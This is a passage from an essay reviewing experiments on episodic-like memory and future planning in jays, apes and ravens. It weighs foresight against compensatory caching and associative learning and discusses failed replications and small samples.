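All these experiments involve a lot of training. A jay needs many trials to learn how fast food spoils, and it may also learn from them that a memory test is coming. Davies, Garcia-Pelegrin and Clayton (2024), in *Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius) show episodic-like memory through the incidental encoding*, point out that such a bird could note the useful facts while the food is being hidden and remember them without thinking back to the event. Zentall illustrates the difference with a question about last night's dinner. Someone who has pizza every Monday can answer without remembering the meal. Most people have to think back to the evening, and they tend to also recall what they were doing beforehand.

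Davies and colleagues therefore tested whether Eurasian jays remembered details that had not mattered when the birds saw them. Seven hand-reared jays watched an experimenter put a mealworm under one of four identical red cups. Each bird then chose a cup by pulling a string to turn it over, and needed to remember only the position of the cup with the worm. The experimenters then used cups that looked different from each other, with coloured card around the string, a coloured shape on the front or a patterned card underneath. For another five to ten trials, the birds could still find the worm by position alone.

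Then the task changed without warning. The bird watched an experimenter bait a cup it could not reach, then spent ten minutes outside while the experimenter moved the cups to another part of the compartment, shuffled them and removed the worms. Only a bird that remembered what the baited cup looked like could find it. The jays chose correctly 70% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, according to Advanced Science News' *Some birds demonstrate episodic memory similar to humans* (2024). Each bird took the test at most three times, once with each kind of marking, and did no better on later tests than on the first, so the birds were probably not learning the task through repetition.

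The jays might still have been paying attention to the markings from the start. To check this, the experimenters ran a control in which they baited a cup, rearranged the cups behind a screen and rewarded the bird for choosing the one with the right markings. The jays kept going to the old position. Davies and colleagues conclude that the birds had not been deliberately learning the markings. That seems likely, but the control shows only that jays trust position over markings when the two disagree. A bird could notice both and use the markings when position doesn't help.

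Pigeons, which don't hoard food, can also answer an unexpected question. Zentall describes pigeons that learned to peck a red light if they had just eaten and a green light if they had not. When the two lights came on unexpectedly during a different task, the pigeons answered correctly more than 66% of the time. They were correct over 80% of the time when the experimenters had also reversed the usual outcome of that task, perhaps because a surprise is easier to remember. The jays' memory over ten minutes is more impressive, since the pigeons had to remember something from only a moment earlier, but an animal evidently doesn't need to be a cacher to have this sort of memory.

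### Why memory is not yet foresight

A jay can remember its stores very well without thinking about the future. When it chooses between the worm side and the peanut side of the tray, it is hungry, the food is in front of it, and it expects to eat within moments. Clayton, Emery and Dickinson, in *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays*, therefore call this anticipation short-term. They look for longer-term planning in how jays hide food, and they count hiding as planning only if the bird adjusts how it hides food to the consequences. Suddendorf and Busby, in *Mental time travel in animals?*, also warned that memory for what, where and when is not convincing evidence of mental time travel.

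If animals use memories to imagine the future, the memory results remove one reason to think that jays cannot plan. But jays could have this kind of memory without being able to plan. Jays that remember their stores recover more of their food, and selection could have improved their memory for that reason alone, as it seems to have done in mountain chickadees.

The urge to hide food is not evidence of planning either. Scrub jays will hide stones when they have no suitable food. Thom and Clayton (2014), in *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, describe separate drives to eat and to cache, and say that the drive to cache persists even when the bird gets nothing back.

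Their own experiments tested whether jays prefer to store food that they will recover soon. Eight scrub jays could spread mealworms over three trays. One tray always came back after 1 hour, another after 25 hours and the third after 49 hours. Over the last three of eight trials, the birds hid about as many worms in the 49-hour tray as in the 1-hour tray. In a second experiment, they hid an average of 5.2 worms when the tray was due back in 7 minutes and 5.0 when it was due back in 26 hours. Mealworms spoil quickly, and in the wild thieves are more likely to take a store that stays in the ground longer, so a jay thinking about recovery had some reason to prefer the earlier tray. The jays may not have learned when each tray came back, or they may not have cared. Either way, the amount a jay stores is weak evidence about foresight. Experiments on which food it stores and where are more informative.

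### Rooms with and without breakfast

In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues, including Clayton and Dickinson, gave eight scrub jays a reason to prefer one hiding place over another. *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* (Yong, 2008) describes the procedure. Each cage had three compartments in a row. In the evening the birds ate powdered pine nuts, which jays cannot store, and then had nothing until morning. For the first two hours of the day, the experimenters kept each bird in one of the two end compartments. One of these always had food and the other never did. Every jay spent three mornings in each, and could eat freely for the rest of the day.

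On the evening of the sixth day, the jays unexpectedly got whole pine nuts and trays of sand in both end compartments, their only chance in the experiment to hide food there. A jay that expected another morning like the last six would benefit from hiding its nuts in the compartment without breakfast, since the other would have food anyway. Pendleton and Clayton (2026) report in *Time in mind* that the birds hid an average of about 16.3 items in the compartment without breakfast and 5.4 in the one with it. If jays had no real preference, a difference at least that large would occur in about 2% of such experiments.

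The jays' current appetite does not explain this result. It might lead a jay to hide more pine nuts, or fewer, but gives it no reason to hide them in one room rather than the other. The jays also weren't repeating something that had worked before, because they had never recovered stored food from either room.

But the jays had been hungry in one of the rooms, and a jay might simply hide food in places it associates with hunger. Raby and colleagues ran a second experiment to test this explanation. Both rooms now had breakfast, always peanuts in one and dog kibble in the other. When the birds could hide both foods in either room, they tended to put peanuts in the kibble room and kibble in the peanut room. A link between one room and hunger in general would not produce this pattern, because the birds had been given breakfast in both.

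The University of Cambridge announced the results in *New research shakes belief that forethought is unique to humans* (2007), in which Clayton credits the jays with "a sophisticated concept of past, present and future". The experiments hardly establish that much, since they tested only one kind of preparation, for the next morning, in a species that specialises in hiding food. They do show that a jay can choose a suitable hiding place at its first opportunity, using what it has learned about the places rather than what happened to food it stored earlier. A concept of the future would explain this, but something simpler might too.

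### Compensatory caching

The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested that the jays might only have been compensating for past shortages. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes her version of compensatory caching, in which a jay evens out the supply by hiding food in each place that differs from what it has found there.

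Amodio and colleagues suggest how this could work. A jay gives every place a weight for each food, and is more likely to hide a food where its weight is higher. The weights start out equal, and whenever the jay finds peanuts somewhere, the peanut weight for that place goes down. After three breakfasts of peanuts in one room and three of kibble in the other, peanuts have the higher weight in the kibble room and kibble has the higher weight in the peanut room, so the jay hides each food where it has not been eating it. In the first experiment, the jays had only one food to hide, and its weight had fallen only in the breakfast room, so they hid most of the nuts in the other room. In this explanation, the jay uses its memory of the previous six mornings without considering the next one.

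Such a rule could have evolved because it protects stores. Shettleworth reasons that some thieves take only one type of food, so a jay that spreads each type widely will not lose all of it to a single raid. Amodio and colleagues also mention that researchers never saw wild American crows hide walnuts close to the walnut trees. The crows carried the nuts up to 2 kilometres away. We would expect this from compensatory caching, but a crow might also avoid the trees because other animals that like walnuts gather there. The independent evidence for the rule is therefore rather weak, and Shettleworth proposed the rule to explain results that were already known.

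Even so, Raby's experiments cannot distinguish the rule from foresight. Each room offered the same thing every morning, so past mornings were the best guide to the next one. A jay compensating for past shortage would therefore cache food in the same room as a jay preparing for a shortage the next day. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to make the next day differ from the average of the past. Amodio and colleagues did this with Eurasian jays, whose behaviour fitted neither account.

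The second experiment may also not have ruled out hunger as an explanation. A jay that has spent two hours eating peanuts may be tired of peanuts but still want kibble, and it could come to associate the peanut room with wanting kibble. It would then hide kibble there without following a rule about evening out supplies or thinking about the next morning. Brea and colleagues gave their simulated birds a similar mechanism.

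### Storing food that the jay does not want yet

The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis concerns choices between a present need and a future one, which Raby's jays did not have to make. Correia, Dickinson and Clayton set up such a conflict in another 2007 study of scrub jays. They relied on specific satiety, in which an animal that has eaten plenty of one food loses interest in that food but not in others.

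The foods were again peanuts and kibble. Suppose the experimenters feed a jay peanuts until it tires of them, then let it hide both foods. It now prefers kibble. Before it gets its stores back, they feed it kibble, so by then it prefers peanuts. A jay that follows its current appetite will hide kibble and later have a store of the wrong food. To do better, it has to hide peanuts just after tiring of them.

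Thom and Clayton report that on the first trial, the jays hid less of the food they had just been eating. The birds could not yet have known what they would be fed before recovering their caches, so this result does not count against foresight. On the second and third trials, they switched to hiding the food they would want later. Correia and colleagues concluded that jays can act for a future need even when it conflicts with a present one, and that the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is therefore wrong about them.

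According to *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines*, Suddendorf and Corballis disputed what the data showed, arguing that the jays had not preferred to store the food that would become more desirable. A bird can change what it hides without showing a preference. For example, a jay might hide eight pieces of kibble and two peanuts on the first trial, then five of each from then on. It would be hiding more of the peanuts that it will want, but never more peanuts than kibble. A jay might do this because it was looking ahead, or because it had become less fussy about what it hid.

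Clayton has kept to the original interpretation. In their 2014 paper, she and Thom write that the birds overcame their current desires, and the 2021 paper she co-wrote with Amodio and colleagues still describes the jays as preferring to store the food they would later lack. But repeating the conclusion does not settle the dispute if it is over the size of the change. An outright preference for the food the birds did not currently want would be much stronger evidence than a weaker preference for the food they wanted.

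Lucy Cheke, who worked with Clayton at Cambridge, had a different worry about the scrub jay studies. *Clever Eurasian jays plan for the future* (2011), a BBC report, quotes her as saying that "we don't know what they know, we only know what they're doing". She explained that the birds might only have learned which foods stored well. A jay that digs up kibble when it is tired of kibble has a disappointing meal, much as it would if the kibble had spoiled. It could conclude that kibble stores badly and hide less of it next time, without anticipating its own appetite.

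Cheke and Clayton tried to exclude this in a 2012 study of four adult Eurasian jays. Each bird had two boxes of different colours to hide food in, and the experimenters used specific satiety to make it want a different food when it searched each one. The jays came to hide in each box the food they would want when they searched it, even when they had little appetite for that food while hiding it. If a jay had decided that one food kept badly, it should have stored less of that food in both boxes.

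This design is better than the earlier one because the same bird has to prepare for two different needs at once. Its main weakness is that it used only four birds. If each jay were equally likely to lean either way, all four would lean in the predicted direction one time in sixteen. Testing each jay over several days gives a better measure of what those four birds do, but it doesn't show how typical they are.

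*Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* regards the satiety experiments as clear evidence against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, but notes that critics do not accept them as evidence of true foresight. The jays may well have acted against a present appetite, and in that sense the hypothesis looks wrong, but an animal can do this without foresight if it has learned that the action turns out well. Similarly, people who take an unpleasant medicine out of habit may not be thinking about their future health.

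### Learning at the moment of recovery

In both satiety studies, the jays hid and recovered food over several rounds, so mnemonic association could explain their choices. On the first round, a jay that is tired of peanuts hides mostly kibble and a few peanuts. At recovery it is tired of kibble, digs up a peanut and enjoys it. Finding the peanut reminds the jay of hiding it, and the enjoyment strengthens its tendency to hide peanuts in that tray. On the next round it hides more of them, without anticipating how it will feel at recovery.

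Clayton, Emery and Dickinson say that jays change what they store even when the interval is too long for reward or punishment at recovery to act directly on the earlier behaviour. Mnemonic association can bridge that interval, but only if the jay remembers what it hid, where and when. The experiments with worms and peanuts tested this kind of memory, so stronger evidence for episodic-like memory in jays also makes this alternative to foresight more plausible.

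Other experiments show that jays readily learn from what they find when they recover their food. Amodio and colleagues cite one in which scrub jays learned to stop storing a food that had always deteriorated by the time they got it back. In another, published by de Kort and colleagues in 2007, two groups of four birds hid worms in tray A while a clear cover closed tray B. A day later the birds could search both trays. One group found its worms still in A, but the experimenters had moved the other group's worms to B. After two rounds, all the birds could hide worms in either tray. The first group still preferred A, while the second now preferred B.

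Learning explains the second group's behaviour at least as well as planning to avoid another theft does. Finding A empty weakened the birds' tendency to hide food there, and two disappointments were enough to reverse their preference. It is not obvious that a planner should have changed trays, because the worms hidden in A had turned up in B, where the bird could eat them, and the bird had no experience of what happened to worms hidden in B. However, the jays may not have realised that these were the same worms.

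Foresight and mnemonic association are hard to tell apart here because they use the same memories and lead to the same behaviour after the same number of trials, so an experimenter can't distinguish them by counting nuts in a tray. Amodio and colleagues say they differ in when the important step happens. If the jay is learning by association, it connects its action with the outcome when it recovers the food, so the connection already exists when it next hides food. If it is planning, it recalls the earlier outcome while hiding the food and uses it to predict the next one.

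### Two explanations against one

Neither alternative to foresight explains all the results. Mnemonic association accounts for those of Correia, de Kort and Cheke and their colleagues, but it requires birds to have recovered food at least once before, and Raby's jays had not. Compensatory caching accounts for Raby's results but fails elsewhere. In de Kort's experiment it even predicts the opposite of what happened, because the second group had found food in B and nothing in A, and a tendency to even out the supply should have sent those birds back to A. Foresight explains all the published results by itself, whereas the other two accounts, as Amodio and colleagues observe, do so only in combination.

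This carries some weight, because a sceptic who can switch to another mechanism whenever the first one fails can explain away any success by a jay. The combined account also needs to explain which influence wins, and why, when compensatory caching pulls a jay towards tray A and its experience at recovery pulls it towards tray B. Neither part of the account explains this. De Kort's results suggest that experience wins, but a convincing account would have predicted that.

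On the other hand, it would not be strange for an animal to have two mechanisms for one job. Amodio and colleagues note that the two processes are compatible and may complement each other. Squirrels, for example, seem to combine an inherited burying routine with learning about thieves. Each mechanism would also benefit a jay in a different way. A jay that spreads its food around should lose less to thieves that specialise in one type of food, and one that learns from recovering its caches stops wasting food in bad places.

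Counting explanations is in any case a poor way to judge which account is simpler, because foresight itself involves several abilities. To plan breakfast, a jay would have to recall particular mornings, work out what the next one will be like, recognise a need it does not yet have and give that need enough weight to change what it does now. Foresight also doesn't explain all caching, since jays hide stones, keep storing food they never get back and show no sign of caring whether a tray returns in an hour or in two days. A defender of foresight therefore has to assume an inflexible urge to hide things as well.

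The jays' urge to cache could be guided by two limited mechanisms together or by a general ability to think about the future. Having to combine two mechanisms counts slightly against the first account, but not enough to make foresight the better explanation of these experiments.

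## Tests of the rival explanations and attempts at replication

Raby's scrub jays found the same breakfast in the same room every time, so their choices fit both planning and compensatory caching. Amodio and colleagues tried to distinguish the two explanations in Eurasian jays by changing the food in each room on a schedule.

### A schedule that separates planning from compensation

The jays could enter three small test compartments from a central one. On each of nine mornings, a jay had 15 minutes with only one of the three open. That compartment held a bowl of powdered peanuts or powdered macadamia nuts, which the jay could eat but not store. The open compartment changed on a three-day cycle and the food on a two-day cycle. About three hours after the ninth visit, the jay returned to find all three compartments open, each with a tray of sand, and a bowl of both nuts in the central one.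 It had 15 minutes to eat or hide the nuts.

K1, K2 and K3 are the compartments, in the order the bird first visited them, and f1 and f2 are the foods. The bird was in K1 on days 1, 4 and 7, where it found f1, then f2, then f1 again. If the pattern continues, it will be back in K1 on day 10 and will find f2. A jay that plans should therefore hide f1 in K1, so that it will have both foods. A jay that compensates for past shortages should hide more f2 there and less f1, because it has found f2 there only once and f1 twice.

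| Compartment | Food on past visits | Food due next | A planner hides | A compensator favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 (days 1, 4, 7) | f1, f2, f1 | f2 on day 10 | f1 | f2 |
| K2 (days 2, 5, 8) | f2, f1, f2 | f1 on day 11 | f2 | f1 |
| K3 (days 3, 6, 9) | f1, f2, f1 | f2 on day 12 | f1 | f2 |

The design works because the bird visits each compartment three times, an odd number. The food in each alternates from visit to visit, so the food due next is the one the bird has found there less often. Amodio and colleagues also allowed for a bird that plans only one day ahead, which would hide food f1 in compartment K1 and nothing in the other two.

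Either kind of planner must have noticed the alternation. A jay might imagine its next morning in K1 but expect it to be like most earlier mornings there. It would then expect f1 and hide f2, as a compensator would. The experiment therefore tests a fairly sophisticated kind of planning, and clear evidence for compensation would not have ruled out a simpler kind.

After an inconclusive first experiment, the researchers suspected that the birds had too much to keep track of. In the second experiment, they gave each jay only its preferred food and left the bowl empty on alternate mornings. A jay that found food on day 1 could expect an empty bowl in K1 on day 10, so it should store food there if it was planning ahead. If it was compensating, it should prefer K2, where it had found food only once. Jays that began with an empty bowl should choose K2 if they were planning, and K1 and K3 if they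 were compensating. The researchers publicly registered their plan before the first of the nine mornings.

### What the Eurasian jays stored

Amodio and colleagues analysed the first experiment by comparing 13 models of how a bird distributes its stores. Each model sets limits on six probabilities, one for every combination of food and compartment. The full planning model, for example, requires f1 to be at least as likely to be stored in K1 or K3 as in K2, and f2 to be at least as likely to be stored in K2 as in the others. The compensation model reverses these inequalities. Other models leave out the compartment, the type of food or the differences between birds.

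For each model, the researchers calculated how probable the birds' actual choices were, averaged over all the values that the model allows. If all the models start out equally credible, the posterior probability of a model M, meaning its probability after seeing the data, is

P(M | data) = P(data | M) / (sum of P(data | M′) over all the models M′)

The averaging penalises a model that would fit almost any result. The table gives the best-scoring version of each account.

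| Account | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The compartment makes no difference | 0.997 | 0.72 |
| Compensatory caching | 0.00001 | 0.16 |
| Planning | 0.0014 | 0.002 |

In the most probable model for the first experiment, each bird had its own preference between the foods but none between compartments. This model was about 700 times as probable as planning. The comparison covers only the models on the list, and a jay that can plan might also spread its food evenly, so the result doesn't imply a 99.7% chance that jays cannot plan. In the second experiment, an even spread was again the most probable model, but it was only about 4.5 times as probable as compensation, which is weak evidence against compensation. Planning did much worse.

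These numbers rest on little data. In the first experiment, six jays hid 62 items. A male called Caracas hid 28 of them, while one bird hid a single item and another hid none. Only one bird, Lisbon, stored food as a planner would. All seven items he hid fitted the planner's pattern, including five of f1 in K1. If each item had an even chance of fitting, the probability that all seven would fit is 1 in 128.

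Planning scored higher than compensation in that experiment only because of Lisbon. Without him, compensation is slightly ahead, at 0.0002 against 0.00008. A year later, in the second experiment, he put seven of his eight items in a compartment where he was due to find food on his next visit, which is the opposite of what a planner should do. It seems more likely that he tends to put most of his food in one place than that he understood the rotation in 2017 but not in 2018. The models count each item as a separate choice, so such a habit can look like strong evidence for whichever explanation predicts that he would store food in that place.

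In the second experiment, three birds divided their stores almost equally. Caracas, for instance, hid 7, 8 and 7 items in the three compartments. The other three leaned towards compensation, but one of them hid only two items in total. These three had all begun with an empty bowl, so they had also found no food on their most recent visits to the compartments they favoured. They might have been either compensating or expecting the next visit to be like the last.

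### Why the jays may not have planned

Amodio and colleagues started with nine jays. Two would not eat both powdered foods and a third became agitated, so six took the first test. Before the second experiment, the researchers had to put one bird down because of an unrelated illness. Another missed the second test because it squeezed through a gap into the wrong compartment on the ninth morning. Six birds completed the second experiment, including five from the first, and each bird took only one test per experiment. The researchers acknowledge that they could have missed moderate effects, and say only that their results are inconsistent with very large ones.

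The Eurasian jays also had less reason to plan than Raby's birds did. Those birds had no food overnight, and if they were in the room without breakfast, they waited two more hours. The Eurasian jays had been without their usual food for about an hour and a half, then spent 15 minutes in a compartment before returning to their aviary. A jay could have foreseen that its bowl would be empty for those 15 minutes and still not thought it worth storing food.

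Amodio and colleagues point to other differences. Raby's rooms never changed, and a wild Eurasian jay, which mostly stores acorns, is unlikely to meet a place where food comes and goes every few days. The Eurasian jays also lived as a group and could watch other birds using the same compartments. But as the researchers observe, neither account specifies how long a jay must spend in a room before its experience affects its storing, or how many changes it can follow. Until someone specifies this, supporters of either account can too easily use such differences to explain away a failed prediction.

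Thom and Clayton's recovery-delay study suggests, more specifically, that jays may not know how far away a future event is. Scrub jays stored about the same amount of food for delays ranging from 7 minutes to 49 hours, and leaving the tray with them for longer made no clear difference either. Thom and Clayton had expected them to prefer the shorter delays, as animals usually do when they choose between rewards. Rats and pigeons rarely tolerate waiting more than a few seconds, and even crows and ravens waited at most 320 seconds to exchange food for something better.

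A 7-minute delay may already be so long that a jay doesn't care whether the wait is longer. Thom and Clayton doubted this, because scrub jays in the earlier satiety experiment had apparently stored food for an appetite they would have 210 minutes later. But the two researchers knew of no evidence that scrub jays can judge how far in the future they will recover their food. Even the Eurasian jays that stored different foods in two boxes may have told the boxes apart by place rather than by time.

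If jays have no sense of which future day comes first, they could not store food only for day 10. They could still do well in Raby's experiment, because a room that never has breakfast is a good place to store food whenever the bird next wakes up there. They would be preparing for a future need, but this would hardly show that they were thinking specifically about tomorrow.

### Repeating Raby's experiment

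Amodio and colleagues called for a direct repeat of Raby's experiments with California scrub jays, but nobody appears to have published one almost twenty years after the original. In the closest attempt, *No evidence for future planning in Canada jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, Martin, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested a different species with a procedure that had produced evidence of planning in scrub jays. The Canada jays stored food where food was usually available, which was the opposite of what the scrub jays had done.

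This result contradicts compensatory caching as much as it does planning, since both predict that the bird will store food in the place without food. Canada jays may simply prefer to store food in places they associate with eating. Or, because they store mainly for winter, they may have no reason to treat the next morning as the time they will need the food.

Canada jays live all year in the forests of northern North America and use stored food both to survive the winter and to feed their young. *Food Caching Decisions in Canada Jays (Perisoreus canadensis)*, a doctoral thesis by Martin, found that captive birds chose to hide food in conifers, which help preserve it, adjusted the nutrients in what they stored, and protected their stores differently depending on the risk of theft. Yet they failed to prepare for a short, predictable period without food. A species can evidently be good at storing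 food without passing this test, as we would expect if separate evolved or learned rules govern each part of the behaviour.

The failure to replicate Raby's scrub jay result in Canada jays makes it harder to extend the result to jays in general, but it cannot show that the result was wrong, because the two species may differ. Among reviews, *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* reports both results, while *Time in mind* still presents the breakfast experiment as a demonstration of looking ahead.

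If Raby's result turned out to be unreliable, foresight would no longer be the only explanation that could cover all the planning results by itself, because mnemonic association could account for those that remained. But the rotating-room experiments did not test mnemonic association, because the jays had no chance to recover their food.

### Attempts to repeat the work on cache protection

Related reports that Eurasian jays protect their stores from other jays that are watching have been checked more directly. In a 2014 study, the jays hid a larger share of their food behind an opaque barrier when another jay was present. In a 2017 study, they favoured a food that the watching jay had just eaten plenty of and so was less likely to steal. These findings concern theft rather than planning for a need, but they come from the same laboratory as the planning experiments and rest on similar numbers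 of birds.

*Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues* (Amodio, Farrar and colleagues, 2021) tested whether jays could combine information about what a watching bird can see with information about what it wants to eat. In the first experiment, seven jays could hide food in a tray that the watcher could see or in one that it could not. Jays that combined the two kinds of information should have hidden more food out of sight when the watcher wanted that food. But the median share hidden out of sight was 17% when the watcher had been eating something else, and 50% when it had already eaten plenty of the same food. The difference was not statistically significant, and its direction was opposite to the prediction.

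A second experiment, in which the jays chose between two foods instead of two trays, also showed no effect. Amodio and colleagues then tested the original effects separately. In their closest repeat of the 2014 study, the jays hid a median of 50% of their food out of sight when another jay was watching and 44% when they were alone, a difference that was far from significant. Another experiment tested whether a transparent barrier had interfered with the 2017 effect, but the effect did not appear with or without it. Across all five experiments, none of the seven directional tests of whether the jays protected their food was significant, and four of the results went in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

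Small changes in method are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the team worked in the original laboratory with many of the same birds and experimenters. But the birds were about five years older and may have learned that their food was safe. In the laboratory's experiments, the watching jay sits in the next compartment and never gets to steal anything, so the jay that hid the food regularly finds it untouched. A jay that learns from what it finds when it returns to its food should eventually stop taking precautions. The same kind of learning explains many of the planning results, and here it would make a real ability disappear with repeated testing.

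Amodio and colleagues say that the original studies probably overestimated the effects, or at least that nobody can produce them reliably in these birds. They do not conclude that jays are unable to protect their stores. They also mention an unpublished attempt to repeat the 2017 finding, which failed too. Several later studies did repeat another of the laboratory's findings on Eurasian jays, that males adjust the food they give their partners to what the female has been eating, although these studies used the same males.

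### What small samples do to the evidence

A small study can miss a real effect and exaggerate the effects it does find. Raby's first experiment had only eight birds, so under the usual assumptions, the average difference between the two rooms is statistically significant only if it is at least 0.84 times the standard deviation of the individual birds' differences. Raby's result was about 1.06 standard deviations. If the true effect were 0.5 standard deviations, an eight-bird experiment would detect it less than a quarter of the time, and would overstate it by at least two-thirds whenever it did.

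If researchers mostly publish their successes, the literature will contain large effects that are hard to replicate. Amodio and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for their failure to find cache protection, though they note that nobody knows how many negative results remain unpublished. A single failed replication also proves little. Even if Raby's estimate were exactly right, an identical experiment with eight new scrub jays would miss statistical significance about one time in four.

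*Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* presents a previously unpublished study that successfully repeated the 1998 findings on what scrub jays remember about their stores. This makes the evidence for memory stronger than the evidence for planning. However, Clayton is an author of both the original and the repeat, so an attempt by an unconnected group would still be useful.

The number of studies also makes the evidence look broader than it is. All nine jays from the rotating-room project also took part in the work on cache protection, some as subjects and some as watchers. If these birds have an unusual temperament, or have learned something odd from years of experiments, that could affect every study that uses them. Ten experiments on one colony are therefore much weaker evidence about Eurasian jays in general than about that colony. For the same reason, the negative results don't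 show that the species cannot plan or guard its food.

An independent check on Eurasian jays may be a long way off. Amodio and colleagues reported in 2021 that no other laboratory in the world housed the species and that their own might not get a new colony. In the meantime, they recommend registering hypotheses in advance and replicating an earlier effect before building a new experiment on it. They also recommend testing each bird more times, which would help distinguish a stable preference from a habit like Lisbon's. Repeated tests are less useful for studying planning, because once a jay has recovered its food, mnemonic association can explain its later choices. Only its first choice is free of that explanation, so researchers would need either many more birds or a new set of rooms and foods for every test.

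## Saving tools and tokens: great apes, ravens and other animals

Inherited habits complicate the work on jays, so other researchers have looked for planning in activities that animals don't do in the wild. For example, a raven that saves a bottle cap to trade with a person the next morning is very unlikely to be acting on a trading instinct.

Most of these experiments use a design that Wolfgang Köhler suggested in the 1920s. Osvath and Persson (2013), in *Great apes can defer exchange*, explain that Köhler's chimpanzees could always see the reward while they prepared to get it. Köhler proposed putting the reward in one room and the means of getting it in another, and letting the animal into the two rooms at different times. Tulving's spoon test uses much the same design.

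Instinct is a weaker explanation for saving tools than for saving food, but how much weaker depends on the species. Chimpanzees routinely use tools in the wild, so they may inherit an interest in sticks. According to Zanutto, Funkhouser and colleagues (2026), in *Bonobos innovate, plan, and transmit tool use*, wild bonobos rarely use tools, and then mainly for social purposes and personal care. Saving a tool for getting food is therefore harder to explain by instinct in bonobos than in chimpanzees.

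### Apes that kept a tool for later

Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported the first of these experiments with apes in *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). Lind (2018) describes the procedure in *What can associative learning do for planning?* Each ape first had at least 11 practice trials in which it learned to get a treat by inserting a tube into an apparatus. The experimenters then blocked the apparatus and let the ape choose from suitable and unsuitable tools. Next, the ape had to go to a waiting room, and the experimenters removed whatever it had left behind. An hour later it could return to the apparatus, but it could get the treat only if it brought back a suitable tool.

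An ape choosing a tool at random would have picked a suitable one 25% of the time. According to Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead*, the five bonobos and five orangutans did better than that as a group, and an orangutan named Dokana succeeded in 15 of 16 trials. Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead* reports an overall success rate of only about 30%, so most of the apes must have done much worse than Dokana.

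In the second experiment, the wait lasted 14 hours, including the night. Dokana still succeeded more than half the time. A bonobo named Kuno succeeded in 8 of 12 trials, better than he had done with the shorter wait. An ape with a 25% chance of success on each trial would succeed in at least 8 of 12 trials only about once in 360 experiments.

In the third experiment, two bonobos and two orangutans needed a hook to reach a bottle of juice an hour later. This time the apes could not see the apparatus when they chose a tool, but they still succeeded. Mulcahy and Call also hoped that using a drink as the reward would rule out hunger as the reason the apes took the right tool. This is not very convincing, since an ape might want juice at any time of day.

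The fourth experiment was a control for simple learning. Two new apes could choose among the tools as before, but they got the reward for bringing the hook back, without having to use it. Apes that were just repeating a rewarded action should have learned to do this, but these two brought a suitable tool in only 2 of 16 trials. Mulcahy and Call concluded that the apes in the other experiments had saved their tools because they would need them.

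The control has three weaknesses. An ape that brings the hook twice gets only two rewards, which leaves it little chance to learn. The new apes also lacked the practice in saving tools that the others had gained in the earlier experiments. And an ape choosing at random would do this badly about one time in five, so the result doesn't show that the apes were avoiding the hook. Lind finds the result hard to interpret.

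### Fruit now or soup later

Mathias and Helena Osvath (2008) made the choice harder by offering food alongside the tool. They tested two female chimpanzees and a male orangutan at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden, according to Live Science's *Like Humans, Other Apes Plan Ahead*. The apes learned to suck fruit soup out of an apparatus with a hose. They then had to choose between the hose and a favourite fruit, knowing from experience that the soup would be available later. They chose the hose more often than the fruit, even though they had to wait 70 minutes to use it.

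An ape might do this without thinking about soup if it had come to like the hose by associating it with soup. The Osvaths tested this in two ways. In one experiment, an ape that had already taken a hose chose again between a hose and fruit, and this time it usually took the fruit. In another, the apes chose among unfamiliar objects, one of which would work much like the hose. They picked that object more often than the others and used it correctly.

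The unfamiliar tools are the better evidence, because none of them had ever been followed by a reward. But an object that works like a hose probably also looks like one, and animals often extend a learned preference to things that look similar. The second choice is easier to explain without planning. An ape might pass up a second hose because one is enough to drink the soup, but it might also lose interest in hoses once it has one, much as jays tire of peanuts.

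The Osvaths called their results conclusive evidence of advanced planning. In 2009 Suddendorf, Corballis and Emma Collier-Baker disagreed, in part because the apes might have chosen the hose for its value to them at that moment. They wanted an experiment in which the animal sees a problem and then chooses among several tools, each right for a different problem. An ape that merely liked useful tools would not know which to take. Osvath defended his work in *Great ape foresight is looking great* (2010). The study had been designed to test whether the apes used something like the human system for remembering and imagining events. That claim is much more specific than the claim that apes can prepare for the future, so it is harder to establish from the choice of a hose.

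Experiments with tokens, objects that an animal can trade for food, gave more confusing results. In *Chimpanzees fail to plan in an exchange task* (2008), Dufour and Sterck trained chimpanzees to trade an object with a person for food. All of the chimpanzees failed when they had to collect the object an hour before the exchange, but three succeeded in a similar test with a tool. Dufour and Sterck concluded that chimpanzees can plan, but only when getting the reward doesn't depend on anyone else.

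Osvath and Persson saw this failure as a problem for the learning explanation. The chimpanzees had received food for the token many times, and if this history was enough to make them want it, they should have collected it. This is a fair objection to the simplest version of the explanation, but the failure is also surprising if chimpanzees can foresee an exchange, since they had no trouble trading when there was no delay.

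Osvath and Persson then repeated the task with two chimpanzees and two orangutans that often traded things with people. The apes learned within 5 to 14 trials to hand over a metal strip, rather than a rope, a cloth or a wooden rod, for about a fifth of a banana. Both species were able to save the strip for a later exchange. The orangutan Naong still chose correctly in all five reminder trials after a two-year gap.

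Apes can therefore manage delayed exchange, but the new result somewhat weakens the argument from the earlier failure, because these apes did collect the object that had brought them food. Osvath and Persson acknowledge that associative learning can't be ruled out after extensive training on a token. The results from monkeys are still hard to explain by learning. Monkeys can learn that an object brings food, yet capuchins and Tonkean macaques failed a delayed exchange, and long-tailed macaques saved tools only after extensive training.

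### Ravens with a stone and a bottle cap

*Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) reports both kinds of test. Ravens don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. Five hand-raised adults took part, four in each kind of test.

For the tool test, each raven learned over five trials to open a box by dropping a stone into it, and could also find out that certain other objects did not work. The next day it saw the box with food inside but had no stone, and the experimenters took the box away. An hour later, in a different place, the raven could take one object from a tray holding the stone and three useless objects. The box came back 15 minutes later. Each raven had 14 test trials, but saw the box beforehand only on the first.

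The token was a bottle cap, which the ravens had exchanged immediately for food in 35 practice trials. In the test, a person who had never traded with them offered the tray, and their usual trading partner appeared elsewhere 15 minutes later. Each bird chose from the tray three times in a row in each of 12 trials.

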